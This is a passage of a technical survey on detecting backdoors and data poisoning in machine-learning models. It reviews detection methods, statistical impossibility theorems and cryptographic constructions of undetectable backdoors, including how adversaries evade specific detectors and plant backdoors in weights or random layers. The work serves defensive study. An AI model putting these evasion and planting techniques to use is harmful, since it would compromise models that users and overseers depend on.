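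Stacking the datamodels gives an n-by-n matrix. The task is now to choose p examples so that the block where their rows and columns meet has the largest sum, after subtracting what p average training examples would contribute. In other words, the defender looks for the p examples that help each other most. The second lemma says that the poisoned examples are the unique best choice if

δ > 2pC√ε·n^(1/4).

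If δ is the gap in strength, as in the assumption, the factor p is unnecessary. The block sum is p times the strength, so both the gap and the error scale with p, and p cancels.

But δ can't be large when p, the number of poisoned images, is large. Any set of p distinct images counts as a feature, including one with p − 1 poisoned images and one clean one. If the poisoned images all help each other equally and nothing else has an effect, this near-copy is weaker than the backdoor by a fraction of about 2/p, which is 19% for ten poisoned images and 0.3% for 750. Khaddaj and colleagues remark that in practice one would allow only a restricted class of features. Without such a restriction, the guarantee is easier to satisfy for a small backdoor than for a large one of the same strength.

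The exact search is NP-hard, and commercial optimisation software needed several days to solve a single instance of a simplified version. The search also requires knowing p, so Khaddaj and colleagues try ten set sizes from 10 to 5,120. For each size, they start from 1,000 random sets and swap examples one at a time as long as the block sum improves. An example's score depends on how often it appears in the final sets, with smaller sets counting for more. The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores. The guarantee applies only to the exact optimum, not to this approximate search.

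### Results on CIFAR-10

They tested eight attacks. Four used false labels, with two different triggers. The other four put the trigger only on images that already belonged to the adversary's target class, so every label was true. In two of these, they also distorted the images to make the network rely more on the trigger. They deleted the examples with the top 10% of scores (20% for the second attack), then retrained the model. The table gives the share of triggered images that got the adversary's label, and the results for Jin, Sun and Rinard's defence.

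| Attack | Stated poisoning rate | No defence | Jin and co-authors | Strongest feature | Clean accuracy lost by the last method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, first trigger | 1.5% | 87.9% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.6 points |
| False labels, first trigger | 5% | 96.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 3.3 |
| False labels, second trigger | 1.5% | 50.5% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.6 |
| False labels, second trigger | 5% | 99.2% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 1.6 |
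| True labels, distorted images | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 3.1 |
| True labels, distorted images | 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 2.2 |
| True labels | 5% | 26.1% | 9.9% | 3.6% | 2.8 |
| True labels | 10% | 50.6% | 26.1% | 3.4% | 2.1 |

The strongest-feature method stopped all eight attacks. Jin, Sun and Rinard's defence did slightly better on the first six and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. It did much worse on the last two, where the poisoned images were ordinary members of their class apart from the trigger and so were the most similar to the hats.

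Khaddaj and colleagues also checked the assumption. Using the true list of poisoned examples, they estimated how strongly the backdoor feature acts on each training example. The estimate was higher for a poisoned example than for a clean one at least 97% of the time in seven attacks, and 61% of the time in the attack where the margin had levelled off. This check compares examples rather than features, as the assumption does, so it doesn't rule out a second feature that acts just as strongly on its own examples. The search is better evidence because it didn't use the list. Its scores ranked a poisoned example above a clean one between 74% and 96% of the time.

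It is unclear how few poisoned examples these attacks used. Khaddaj and colleagues report putting a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, in a preliminary experiment. Random halves of the training set should then contain about 250 of these images, but the plotted counts range from 24 to 52. Those counts fit a total of about 75, which is 1.5% of a single class. If the rates in the table are also shares of one class, the smallest attacks used 75 poisoned images instead of 750. Either way, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 deleted images were not poisoned.

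### Honest features that are just as strong

All the triggers in those eight attacks were artificial patterns. Khaddaj and colleagues didn't run their detector on the hats or on any other natural group. Yet their example of a strong feature is a natural one, a rare breed of dog. Each added photograph of the breed quickly improves accuracy on it, while adding photographs with sky or grass makes little difference.

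The assumption fails in the simplest mixture model. Suppose that no group carries information about another, and that one group consists of ten poisoned examples and another of ten clean ones. Strength depends on the labels in the training set, and a learner that treats all labels alike cannot distinguish true labels from false ones. The two groups are therefore equally strong, so no positive δ exists. The search may return either group or a mixture of both.

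Real networks apply what they learn from one group to others, which can help the defender. If an attacker labels pictures of Southwest jets "truck", the other planes in the training set push the network towards "plane", so the false label starts with a very low margin. Correctly labelled pictures of a rare dog breed start with a higher margin because the breed resembles other dogs. But a correctly labelled group can also start with a low margin if it looks like another class. If nearly every training picture of open water shows a ship, a few seaplanes labelled "plane" will start low and depend on each other to be learned, as the poisoned jets do.

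In the hat example, this comparison favors the attacker. The photographs show real cats with true labels, so the margin is already high when the training set contains no other hats, and each added hat may increase it only a little. But training on these photographs can change the model's answer when someone puts a hat on a dog. Strength is measured on the training examples that have the feature, while an adversary who uses true labels cares about other inputs. The last two rows of the table show that the method can still work in such cases, but with an artificial pattern and far more than ten images.

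Strength is also harder to measure in small groups. The definition of strength excludes the example whose margin is being measured, but the proof includes it, so the example's own weight is one of the p weights in the average. This hardly matters in a group of 1,000, but in a group of ten that weight is one of only ten being averaged, and networks often memorise unusual examples individually.

Khaddaj and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that any feature stronger than the backdoor would itself make a more effective backdoor, so a defender has no reason to single out the weaker one. This is reasonable for tennis balls, since a defender may want to know about any feature that can take over a prediction. It is less convincing for the rare breed, because a model should recognise that breed, and deleting its photographs removes the examples the model needs to do so.

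### Evidence on the assumption since 2023

For ordinary triggers, the assumption has some independent support. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) found that triggers in text correlate with their labels far more than harmless features do, and a filter based on this almost completely stopped attacks that insert words. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) relies on the related observation that networks learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. It tested its defence against an adaptive attack designed to slow this learning, and the backdoor worked on 99.99% of triggered images without the defence and on none with it.

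Other results show that a working backdoor needn't stand out. *BAN* (2024) examined the features inside poisoned networks and found that a simple patch was less prominent than several more elaborate triggers, although it worked on 99.71% of triggered images. This evidence is indirect, because prominence is measured inside one network, while strength is measured by comparing many trained networks. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), a medium-strength trigger on synthetic data worked 30% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%, and 67% at 5%. An adversary may be content with 30%, and such a backdoor need not be the strongest feature in the data. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) proves that, for a class of linear models, success peaks at a finite trigger size, so enlarging the trigger doesn't always help the adversary.

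The method also needs accurate datamodels, and training 100,000 networks to estimate them is infeasible for large models. Influence functions are a substitute that takes less computation, because they estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. But Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that they tend to underestimate the effect of removing a set of examples, which is what matters for a backdoor. They describe simple poisoning attacks that would evade detectors based on influence functions, and a corrected version of these functions that would detect the attacks. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, showed that an adversary can also tamper with the estimates.

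The label-only attack that Dey and Islam studied falls outside the framework. Its backdoor works on 99.7% of triggered images from the chosen class, but no training image contains the trigger, so the trigger's feature has no support and its strength is undefined. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, though the relabelled images might still reinforce each other enough for the search to find them.

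## Detection as a statistical test, with the clean distribution known or unknown

In the hat example, honest and poisoned data had exactly the same distribution, so no test could distinguish them. Most attacks change the distribution at least slightly. Whether a test can detect this depends on the size of the change, the number of examples and what the defender knows.

### How distance limits a test

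Let P be the distribution of clean examples, labels included, and Q the distribution of poisoned ones. If the adversary replaces each training example with probability ρ, the training set consists of n draws from the mixture (1 − ρ)P + ρQ. A test decides whether a training set came from this mixture or from P. Its error is the average of its false alarm rate and its miss rate, so random guessing has an error of 1/2.

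The lowest possible error is (1 − D)/2, where D is the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and poisoned training sets. The Neyman–Pearson test achieves it by flagging a training set whenever the mixture makes that set at least as probable as P does. For a single example, the distance between P and the mixture is ρ·TV(P, Q), where TV is total variation distance. With n examples it grows at most n-fold, so

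error ≥ 1/2 − (nρ/2)·TV(P, Q).

Here nρ is the expected number of poisoned examples. The bound is informative only if nρ·TV(P, Q) is below 1. With 100 poisoned examples, TV(P, Q) would have to be below 0.01. But for Southwest planes labelled "truck", TV(P, Q) is close to 1, because such examples almost never occur in clean data.

If the adversary adds no examples and only relabels the natural members of a group of mass a, the distance D is at most na for any clean distribution. With 50,000 examples and a group of mass one in a million, a test can flag poisoned sets at most five percentage points more often than clean ones. But most such sets contain no member of the group to relabel, so this adversary usually achieves nothing. To teach the model a backdoor, the adversary must add examples, and D then depends on how many.

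### The TrojAI decomposition

Reese and colleagues break down the distance between the task a model should perform and the task a backdoored model performs. Each task is a joint distribution of inputs and labels. Four quantities determine the bounds:

- Pr(B) is the clean probability of the inputs that activate the backdoor once they carry the trigger.
- κ is Pr(B) divided by the clean probability of the triggered versions of those inputs.
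- b sets how common triggered inputs are in the backdoor task, relative to Pr(B).
- Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two tasks differ in their labels for triggered inputs.

If κb is at least 1, then

(b/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ)·Pr(B) ≤ distance ≤ (b/Z)·Pr(B),

where Z is a factor, usually close to 1, that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an added pattern works on 10% of inputs and makes each of them a million times rarer, and b = 0.1. The two bounds then almost coincide, and the distance is about 1% for any Δ.

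The same formula can describe a natural trigger. The adversary adds nothing to the input, so κ = 1 and Pr(B) is the mass of the group. If Southwest planes have a mass of one in a million and b = 1, the distance is at most one in a million. This figure applies when someone tests the model on natural inputs. In the poisoned training set, the planes have about 2,000 times their natural share, so b is about 2,000 and the distance rises to 0.2%.

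Real backdoors also have side effects. Reese and colleagues note that triggers similar to the intended one may also work, which increases Pr(B), and that some inputs without the trigger may get different labels, which increases b. For example, a backdoor triggered by one airline's planes might also be triggered by planes with similar paint.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the decomposition in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* and tested whether distance predicts detection. For each of six attacks on four image datasets, they trained 200 backdoored models and tried to tell them from 200 clean ones with six detectors. They rescaled the best detector's accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and perfect detection scored 1. The correlation between this score and their estimate of the distance was 0.98.

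That correlation depends on a few clusters, because four of the six attacks had distances close to the maximum. In a second experiment on CIFAR-10, Tang and colleagues varied the distance in nine steps and again found a correlation of 0.98. But they used added patterns as triggers, fixed the poisoning rate at 10% of one class, and divided the distance by Pr(B) and b. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how detection changes as a group becomes rarer.

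### Four defenders with increasing knowledge

The Neyman–Pearson test requires the defender to know both P and Q. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, by Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, compares this defender with three who know less:

- The first has the trained model and some clean examples.
- The second has the training set and some clean examples.
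- The third has the training set and knows P exactly.
- The fourth has the training set and knows both P and Q.

Each defender can do at least as well as the one before, because someone with the training set can train the model, someone who knows P can generate clean examples, and someone who knows Q can ignore it. So if detection is impossible for the third defender, it is also impossible for the first two. This ordering assumes that the adversary tampers only with data. An adversary who runs the training can hide a backdoor in the random choices made during training, as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves for one class of networks.

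Pichler and colleagues count a detector as successful at level α if its error is at most α for every allowed pair of P and Q. The error includes both missed attacks and false positives, because a detector that flags everything catches every attack but is no better than guessing. They observe that almost all published defences were evaluated only on backdoored models, without a false positive rate for clean ones.

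In every allowed pair, P and Q must be a minimum distance apart, since even the fourth defender fails when they are nearly identical. Pichler and colleagues require TV(P, Q) to be at least 1 − β. With β = 0.001, the poisoned examples come from a distribution that barely overlaps the clean one.

### The impossibility theorem

Their Theorem 1 concerns the third defender, who knows P but not Q. If the number of possible examples is infinite and β is above zero, no detector can guarantee an error below 1/2. If the number is finite, say K, the training set must have at least

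n ≥ ln(2α)/2 + √[(ln 2α)²/4 + (βK − 1)·ln(1/(2α))]

examples. For large K, this is roughly √(βK·ln(1/(2α))). The table gives the values that Pichler and colleagues calculate for α = 0.1 and β = 0.001.

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Minimum training set |
|---|---|---|
| LISA traffic signs | 10⁷³⁹⁸¹¹ | 10³⁶⁹⁹⁰⁴ |
| ImageNet | 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ | 10¹⁸¹²⁵² |
| CIFAR-10 | 10⁷³⁹⁸ | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |
| MNIST | 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | 10⁹⁴² |
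| MNIST in pure black and white | 10²³⁶ | 10¹¹⁶ |
| Adult (census records) | 10²² | 10⁹ |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 3 × 10¹³ | 10⁵ |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 2 million | 10 |

In the proof, the adversary draws a secret list of M examples from P and picks every poisoned example from it at random. Because the list came from P, the poisoned examples look like ordinary clean draws to anyone who doesn't know the list, until the same entry appears twice. With a list of a trillion photographs and 50,000 training examples, the chance of any repeat is about 0.1%. Repeats become likely once the training set has on the order of √M examples, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 are likely to share a birthday.

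The bound doesn't depend on the poisoning rate, so it holds even if every training example comes from the secret list. It also doesn't depend on the number of extra clean examples, because a defender who knows P learns nothing new from them.

The theorem also extends to run-time detection. Suppose a detector is given either a clean input to a clean model or a triggered input to a backdoored model, each with probability 1/2. If there are infinitely many possible examples, no detector can guarantee an error below 1/2.

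### Where uniform data enters the proof

The theorem doesn't assume uniform data, since a detector must work for every allowed pair of P and Q. But the proof needs only one hard case, and that case uses a uniform P. The minimum sizes in the table therefore apply to a detector that must handle uniform data, among other possibilities. They are not estimates for the actual distributions of photographs or census records. Uniform distributions also appear in an example, but only to illustrate why P and Q need a minimum distance.

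The difficulty of testing whether data follows a known distribution depends on that distribution. Among reference distributions on at most k values, the uniform one is the hardest to test against, according to *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (2023). Valiant and Valiant argued that the sample size should therefore depend on the particular reference distribution and not just on the number of possible values, as *Instance-Optimal Uniformity Testing and Tracking* (2025) recounts.

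The secret-list argument still works without uniformity, by a short derivation that isn't in the paper. The proof uses uniformity only to show that the list is far from P. If the most likely example has probability p, a list of M examples has a clean probability of at most Mp, so its distance from P is at least 1 − Mp. The remaining steps don't change, so the bound holds for any fixed P, with 1/p in place of K.

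For census records, if the most common record had a probability of one in a million, the bound would fall from billions of examples to about 40. The result for images remains strong because exact photographs almost never recur by chance. Even if some CIFAR-sized image had a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the minimum would be about 4 × 10⁴⁸ examples. If no single example has positive probability, as in any distribution with a density, the error is 1/2 even though TV(P, Q) is exactly 1. The impossibility therefore comes from not knowing Q, and it applies to non-uniform data too.

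### An undetectable adversary who does no harm

In the proof, examples on the secret list have the same labels as clean data. A training set with no repeated examples is therefore statistically the same as an honest one, and so is the model trained on it. The formal definition requires only that the adversary draw examples from a different distribution, not that the backdoored model misbehave.

The theorem thus rules out a universal test of whether training data came from P, but not a test that catches every harmful backdoor. False labels are much easier to catch if the defender knows P, because P includes the labels. If honest labellers never mistake a Southwest plane for a truck, a single Southwest plane labelled "truck" proves tampering.

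Pichler and colleagues give a harmful attack, but against a particular family of detectors. Their data consists of two Gaussian clouds with labels +1 and −1. The detector multiplies each point by its label, projects the result onto a fixed direction and checks whether the projections have the expected distribution. The adversary knows the direction, and flips labels and shifts points so that the projections keep exactly that distribution. With 150 examples, about half of them poisoned, the attack moved the classifier's decision boundary, but the test did not flag the data (p = 0.24).

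Projected onto the perpendicular direction, the same poisoned points lie about seven standard deviations from the clean ones, by a direct calculation from the published settings. A defender who chose the direction after the attack, or kept it secret, would probably have detected the poisoning. The secret list is different because a randomly chosen list defeats every detector at once. The harmful example supports the paper's advice that a defence should remain secure when the adversary knows how it works, but it doesn't show that one harmful attack can evade all defences.

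### When there are few possibilities

Theorem 2 gives a positive result for the defender who knows P. The detector measures the total variation distance between P and the observed frequencies in the training set, and flags the set if the distance is at least ρ(1 − β)/2. Its error is at most α if

α > 2K·exp(−2nρ²(1 − β)²/K²).

This holds for any known P, however uneven, but the defender needs a lower limit on the poisoning rate to set the threshold. With ten possible examples, 1% poisoning, β = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the formula requires a sample of about 2.7 million.

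The two theorems leave a wide gap between the number of examples that detection requires and the number that guarantees it. The Iris dataset contains 150 flowers, and Theorem 1 requires about 59. But Theorem 2 guarantees detection only with more than 4 × 10¹³, even if the adversary supplies every example. So the table shows only that Theorem 1 doesn't rule out universal detection for Iris, not that such detection works.

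A defender can reduce the number of possibilities by recording only which group each example belongs to. For example, there may be 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images but only 1,000 groups. This works only if the adversary noticeably changes the frequencies of those groups.

### Learning the test from clean examples

Real defenders have to learn about P from examples. Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input comes from outside the clean distribution. Pichler and colleagues treat the whole training set as a single input. They call the task learnable if one method's error gets arbitrarily close to the best possible error as the number of clean examples grows, at a rate that holds for all allowed pairs of P and Q.

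By Theorem 3, the task is learnable exactly when a defender with enough clean examples can come arbitrarily close to the error of a defender who knows both distributions. For example, if P comes from a short known list and each entry allows only one Q, such a defender can identify P, and therefore Q, and use the Neyman–Pearson test.

If one P allows many different Qs, clean data isn't enough to determine which one the adversary chose. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) contains a general impossibility theorem for such cases. It applies when nearly all the clean and outside probability can be distributed freely over arbitrarily large families of separate regions. The theorem rules out "uniform" detection, where "uniform" means that one guarantee covers all allowed distributions, not that the data is uniform.

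Restricting the possible attacks therefore helps detection more than assuming a particular shape for the clean data. Pichler and colleagues conclude that detectors need assumptions about the adversary or the data, and acknowledge that detection can work in specific settings.

### Counting a rare group

A defender who suspects a particular group can count its members. The following example is an elementary calculation, not a published result. If the group has probability 0.0001 under the clean distribution, a clean training set of 1,000,000 examples should contain about 100 members, with a standard deviation of 10.

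If the adversary adds 50 members, the count rises to about 150. Clean data would produce a count that high only about twice in a million training sets, so a defender who knows the group and its mass will notice. Adding ten members would not stand out, because clean data produces an excess of ten or more 17% of the time. Even the best test based on the count has an error of about 31% for ten extra examples, compared with about 1% for 50. The general bound at the start of this section is uninformative in both cases.

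The defender may not know which group to check. Checking many groups creates more chances for a false alarm, so each group needs a higher threshold. The table shows the excess required to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, assuming every group has a mass of 0.0001.

| Groups examined | Excess needed, bell curve | Excess needed, exact Poisson calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 44 | 48 |
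| 1,000,000 | 53 | 59 |

Suppose the defender tested a million groups of this size by trying many combinations of colour, background and object. The groups would have to overlap, and about two clean ones would have an excess of 50 or more examples by chance, so the adversary's 50 would no longer stand out. But 100 extra examples would still be conspicuous, because the detection threshold rises slowly with the number of groups tested.

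These calculations require knowing the group's mass in the clean distribution. Without it, the excess can't be computed, because a clean group of mass 0.00015 would also produce 150 members on average in a million examples. A trusted second sample could be used to estimate the mass, but it would have to be large. In another million clean examples, the group would appear about 100 times. If the true frequencies were equal, a split of 150 to 100, or one more extreme in that direction, would have a probability of about one in 1,000. In 10,000 clean examples, the group would appear only about once.

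Comparing two unknown distributions is harder still when no particular group is suspected. *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* gives the optimal sample size, up to a constant factor, as the larger of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and k^(1/2)/ε², for k possible values and distance ε. With 10,000 groups and a distance of 50 in a million, this is on the order of 4 × 10¹⁰ examples. This is the worst case, in which small changes are spread over many groups. It is much easier to find 50 examples added to a single group.

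### The two effects of rarity

A backdoor planted in a rarer group is harder to find with random tests of the model, but a fixed number of poisoned examples stands out more in the training set. The table shows the size of both effects for 50 extra examples in a set of 1,000,000. The last column assumes that the defender knows the group and its probability mass.

| Mass of the group | Random inputs for a 95% chance of testing the group | Expected clean members | Chance of at least 50 extra in clean data |
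|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 10,000 | 31% |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 100 | 0.0002% |
| 0.000001 | 3,000,000 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁷ |

An adversary who targets the most common of these groups can hide the added examples among 10,000 honest ones, but a few hundred random inputs will probably include a member of the group. If the adversary targets the rarest group instead, random testing becomes impractical, but the group will have about 51 examples when the defender expects one.

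However, the number of poisoned examples the adversary needs may depend on the group's size. Against the locally dependent learners of Jagielski and colleagues, the false labels only have to outnumber the true ones. That takes 101 poisoned examples for a group with 100 honest members, an excess of ten standard deviations, but only two for a group with one honest member, for a total of three. Clean data would contain three or more members of that smaller group about 8% of the time, so the count alone would not expose the attack, even to a defender who knew the group's exact probability mass.

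## How far cryptographic hardness reaches poisoned data

So far, detection has failed because the data held too little evidence or because the defender didn't know what the adversary would do. Most of the strongest proofs that backdoors are undetectable come from cryptography. These proofs rely on computational hardness instead and don't need uniform data, but their adversary tampers with the model or the training process, not with the training examples.

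### Signatures and rigged random numbers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest firm can keep a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing a few details. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the firm's classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than any power of 1/n as the key length n grows. A black-box detector can only query the classifier, while a white-box detector sees every weight.

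"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" uses digital signatures for its black-box result. In a signature scheme, a private key produces signatures and a public key lets anyone check them. The backdoored classifier checks part of each input for a valid signature and changes the output if it finds one. This construction works with every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

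In the single-unit network with a hidden corner, a defender could read the trigger from the weights. Here the weights contain only the public key, so even a defender who has them can't find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. That defender can still easily notice the backdoor, because they can see the checking routine.

The triggers are extremely rare, and this doesn't depend on uniform data. If clean inputs carried valid signatures with noticeable probability, anyone could forge a signature by drawing clean inputs until one passed the check, which would break the signature scheme. So valid signatures have negligible mass under every distribution that an efficient algorithm can sample without the private key. A natural group can't be rare in this sense, because its mass doesn't shrink as keys get longer.

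The white-box result concerns Random Fourier Features, a method that gives a network one hidden layer of random weights and trains only the output weights. The firm uses the honest training data and the honest algorithm, but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret direction. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient detector can recognise the backdoored network, even with full access to it and the training data, if certain standard lattice problems are hard. Cryptographers rely on the same problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

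This theorem holds for any data distribution because the data is used only after the random weights are drawn. If a detector could recognise the backdoored network, someone could train the output layer on the data and then run the detector to recognise the rigged weights. The data is the same whether the weights are rigged or random, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

The backdoor has other weaknesses. Its key is a fixed vector that the firm adds to an input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the key. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that people without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key produces.

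Goldwasser and colleagues briefly consider data poisoning and doubt that it could be undetectable by their definition, because spectral methods find poisoned examples. That is weak evidence that poisoning aimed at rare groups can be detected, since spectral signatures missed most of the poisoned examples in Jagielski and colleagues' subpopulation attacks.

### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided that honest developers obfuscate their networks before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its designs or training data.

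The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. A backdoored network behaves differently from the original, so the theorem also assumes that one-way functions exist. Under both assumptions, every such training pipeline has a backdoor that no efficient white-box detector can recognise, and seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The result places no condition on the shape of the data distribution.

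The hardness depends on what kind of networks honest developers normally release. If those are readable, an obfuscated one stands out immediately. Indistinguishability obfuscation is also currently far too slow for practical use, so the theorem covers models that could exist in principle, not those now in circulation.

### Backdoors hidden in noise

The weights of an ordinary trained network follow no known distribution, so a suspect network can't be checked against one. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) instead constructs a clean reference f′ by adding Gaussian noise to some weights in the final layers of a trained image classifier f. The backdoored model is f with the same kind of noise plus a small component along a secret direction in which most coordinates are zero.

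Telling the two apart is an instance of Sparse PCA detection. Given t vectors of length d, the problem is to decide whether they are standard normal noise or have extra variance θ along an unknown direction with only k nonzero coordinates. Choudhary and colleagues assume the problem is hard when k is at most √d and θ is small compared with k√(log d / t). This assumption is related to the planted clique conjecture, that no efficient algorithm can detect a hidden group of well under √n mutually connected points in a random network of n points.

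When the defender subtracts the original values from an altered column of weights and rescales the result, they get one of the t vectors. A detector with a constant advantage would therefore solve Sparse PCA. This guarantee is weaker than the usual cryptographic one because the detector's advantage only has to approach zero as the layers get wider, not be negligible.

The assumption permits a detectable backdoor at its upper limit, k = √d, which is also the value used in the experiments. A defender who knows the original weights and the noise level can sum the squares of all t·d rescaled numbers. The secret component raises this sum by tθ on average, while the sum's standard deviation under pure noise is about √(2td). When k = √d, the assumption allows θ to grow slightly faster than √(d/t), so the defender can detect the backdoor from the sum. A weaker component or a smaller k avoids this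 problem.

The choice of f′ as the clean reference matters more. Choudhary and colleagues argue that f′ must count as clean because it gives the same label as f on every input. But their proof assumes only that f scores its top label above the others by a clear margin on nearly all of the data. A rare group could lie entirely in the rest. The assumption also doesn't cover images that carry a trigger, because those aren't drawn from the data distribution. In tests of three network types on three datasets, f and f′ gave the same label to 97.17% to 99.97% of images. The largest disagreement, about 2.8%, is almost fifty times green cars' share of CIFAR-10.

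A detector could also look for the noise. It would then reject f′ along with the backdoored model, and the paper counts rejecting f′ as a false alarm. But a customer might accept that false alarm, because an honest supplier has no obvious reason to add noise to a finished network.

In some of the experiments, checking accuracy alone would have caught most of the backdoored models. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean reference models averaged 86.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and backdoored models averaged 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3. If both distributions are roughly normal, a cut-off at 85% flags about 94% of the backdoored models and almost no clean ones. The three published detectors in the study had an average advantage of only 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The accuracy check would be much less useful for vision transformers, whose average fell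 only from 97.5% to 97.3%. These results don't contradict the theorem, which concerns ever wider layers, but its guarantee evidently doesn't extend to networks of this size.

### Statistically close models

A detector with unlimited computing power could defeat all the constructions above. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds even against such a detector. Their networks start with a fixed m-by-n matrix of Gaussian random numbers, with m much smaller than n. The remaining layers can be trained freely as long as they don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The adversary rigs the matrix so that it maps a secret vector almost to zero.

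Up to logarithmic factors, the total variation distance between the complete descriptions of the honest and backdoored networks is at most of order √(m/n). This bound holds for any data distribution, because the training data and the rest of the training are identical in the two cases, and processing two distributions in the same way can't increase the distance between them. The bound is nearly tight, because a detector can already achieve an advantage of order √(m/n) by summing the squares of the matrix entries.

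√(m/n) is 0.1 when n = 10,000 and m = 100. In the paper's demonstration on small clothing images, the matrix is 256 by 784, so √(m/n) is 0.57 and the theorem guarantees little. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance for particular networks to future work.

Adding this backdoor's secret vector to an input changes the input substantially but hardly changes the network's output, so the backdoor does not force a chosen wrong label. Without the key, finding any two inputs that differ this much but give nearly the same output is hard under lattice assumptions. Outsiders with enough computing power could therefore use the backdoor, although no detector, however powerful, can tell that it is present.

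### What the adversary controls

The table compares the five constructions. "Condition on the data" means a condition that the undetectability proof needs.

| Construction | What the adversary alters | What the detector sees | Assumption | Condition on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Finished classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions | An efficient algorithm can sample it |
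| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Random hidden weights | Network and training data | Hard lattice problems | An efficient algorithm can sample it |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Network, before obfuscation | Whole network | One-way functions and obfuscation | No particular shape |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights of the final layers | Whole network | Hardness of Sparse PCA | Clear margin on nearly all inputs |
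| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random first layer | Whole network | None | Inputs are whole numbers in a fixed range |

Dropping the uniform assumption therefore does not weaken these proofs. But the training set contains no poisoned examples for a defender to find. The defender could get a clean model by retraining on the same data with fresh random numbers. If an adversary had poisoned the data instead, retraining would plant the backdoor again.

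### Recognising a trigger at run time

The adversary has to reveal a trigger in order to use the backdoor, which gives a run-time detector something to examine. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, studies this task as a game:

1. The adversary picks a data distribution D and an original classifier f from a given class.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
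3. The adversary picks a backdoored classifier f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of the data.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and has to decide which.

The defender sees the whole classifier and can draw inputs from the distribution D, labelled by that classifier. Since the adversary picks D, a defender's strategy that always wins also works for non-uniform data.

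With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is about 1 − dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class, up to a constant factor in front of dε and never below 1/2. Detection therefore becomes reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender wins by predicting the label that the original classifier would have given the suspect input. To do this, the defender draws about 1/(5ε) labelled examples, few enough that they probably include none on which f and f* disagree, and runs a learning algorithm on them to predict the label. The defender repeats this with fresh examples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the classifier's actual output. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each prediction uses about 200,000 examples, and the proof guarantees a win about 98.5% of the time.

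Rarity helps the defender in this game. A smaller ε makes a backdoor harder to find by random testing, but it also lets the defender learn from more examples before the backdoor distorts them. The threshold is still hard to meet for neural networks, whose VC dimension is typically at least as large as the number of weights. For a network with ten million weights, ε would have to be far below one in ten million.

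When ε is larger, the adversary can win by using roughly uniform data. The proof uses d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. These inputs are about equally likely and are labeled at random, so flipping one label produces a classifier that looks like any other.

The game doesn't cover rare subpopulations because it chooses the trigger at random. If Southwest planes make up one in a million inputs, the game picks one as the trigger about once in a million rounds. A defender who failed in every one of those rounds would lose at most 0.00005 percentage points of overall success. Christiano and colleagues need the random choice because an adversary who could pick the trigger could easily make the backdoor undetectable. An adversary who deliberately targets one airline's planes can pick the trigger.

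The function class matters more when the defender has limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class from examples under every distribution, an efficient defender can win the game when ε is small enough. But they also prove that for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In the proof, f is an obfuscated function whose outputs look random, and f* is an obfuscated version of the same function with one output flipped.

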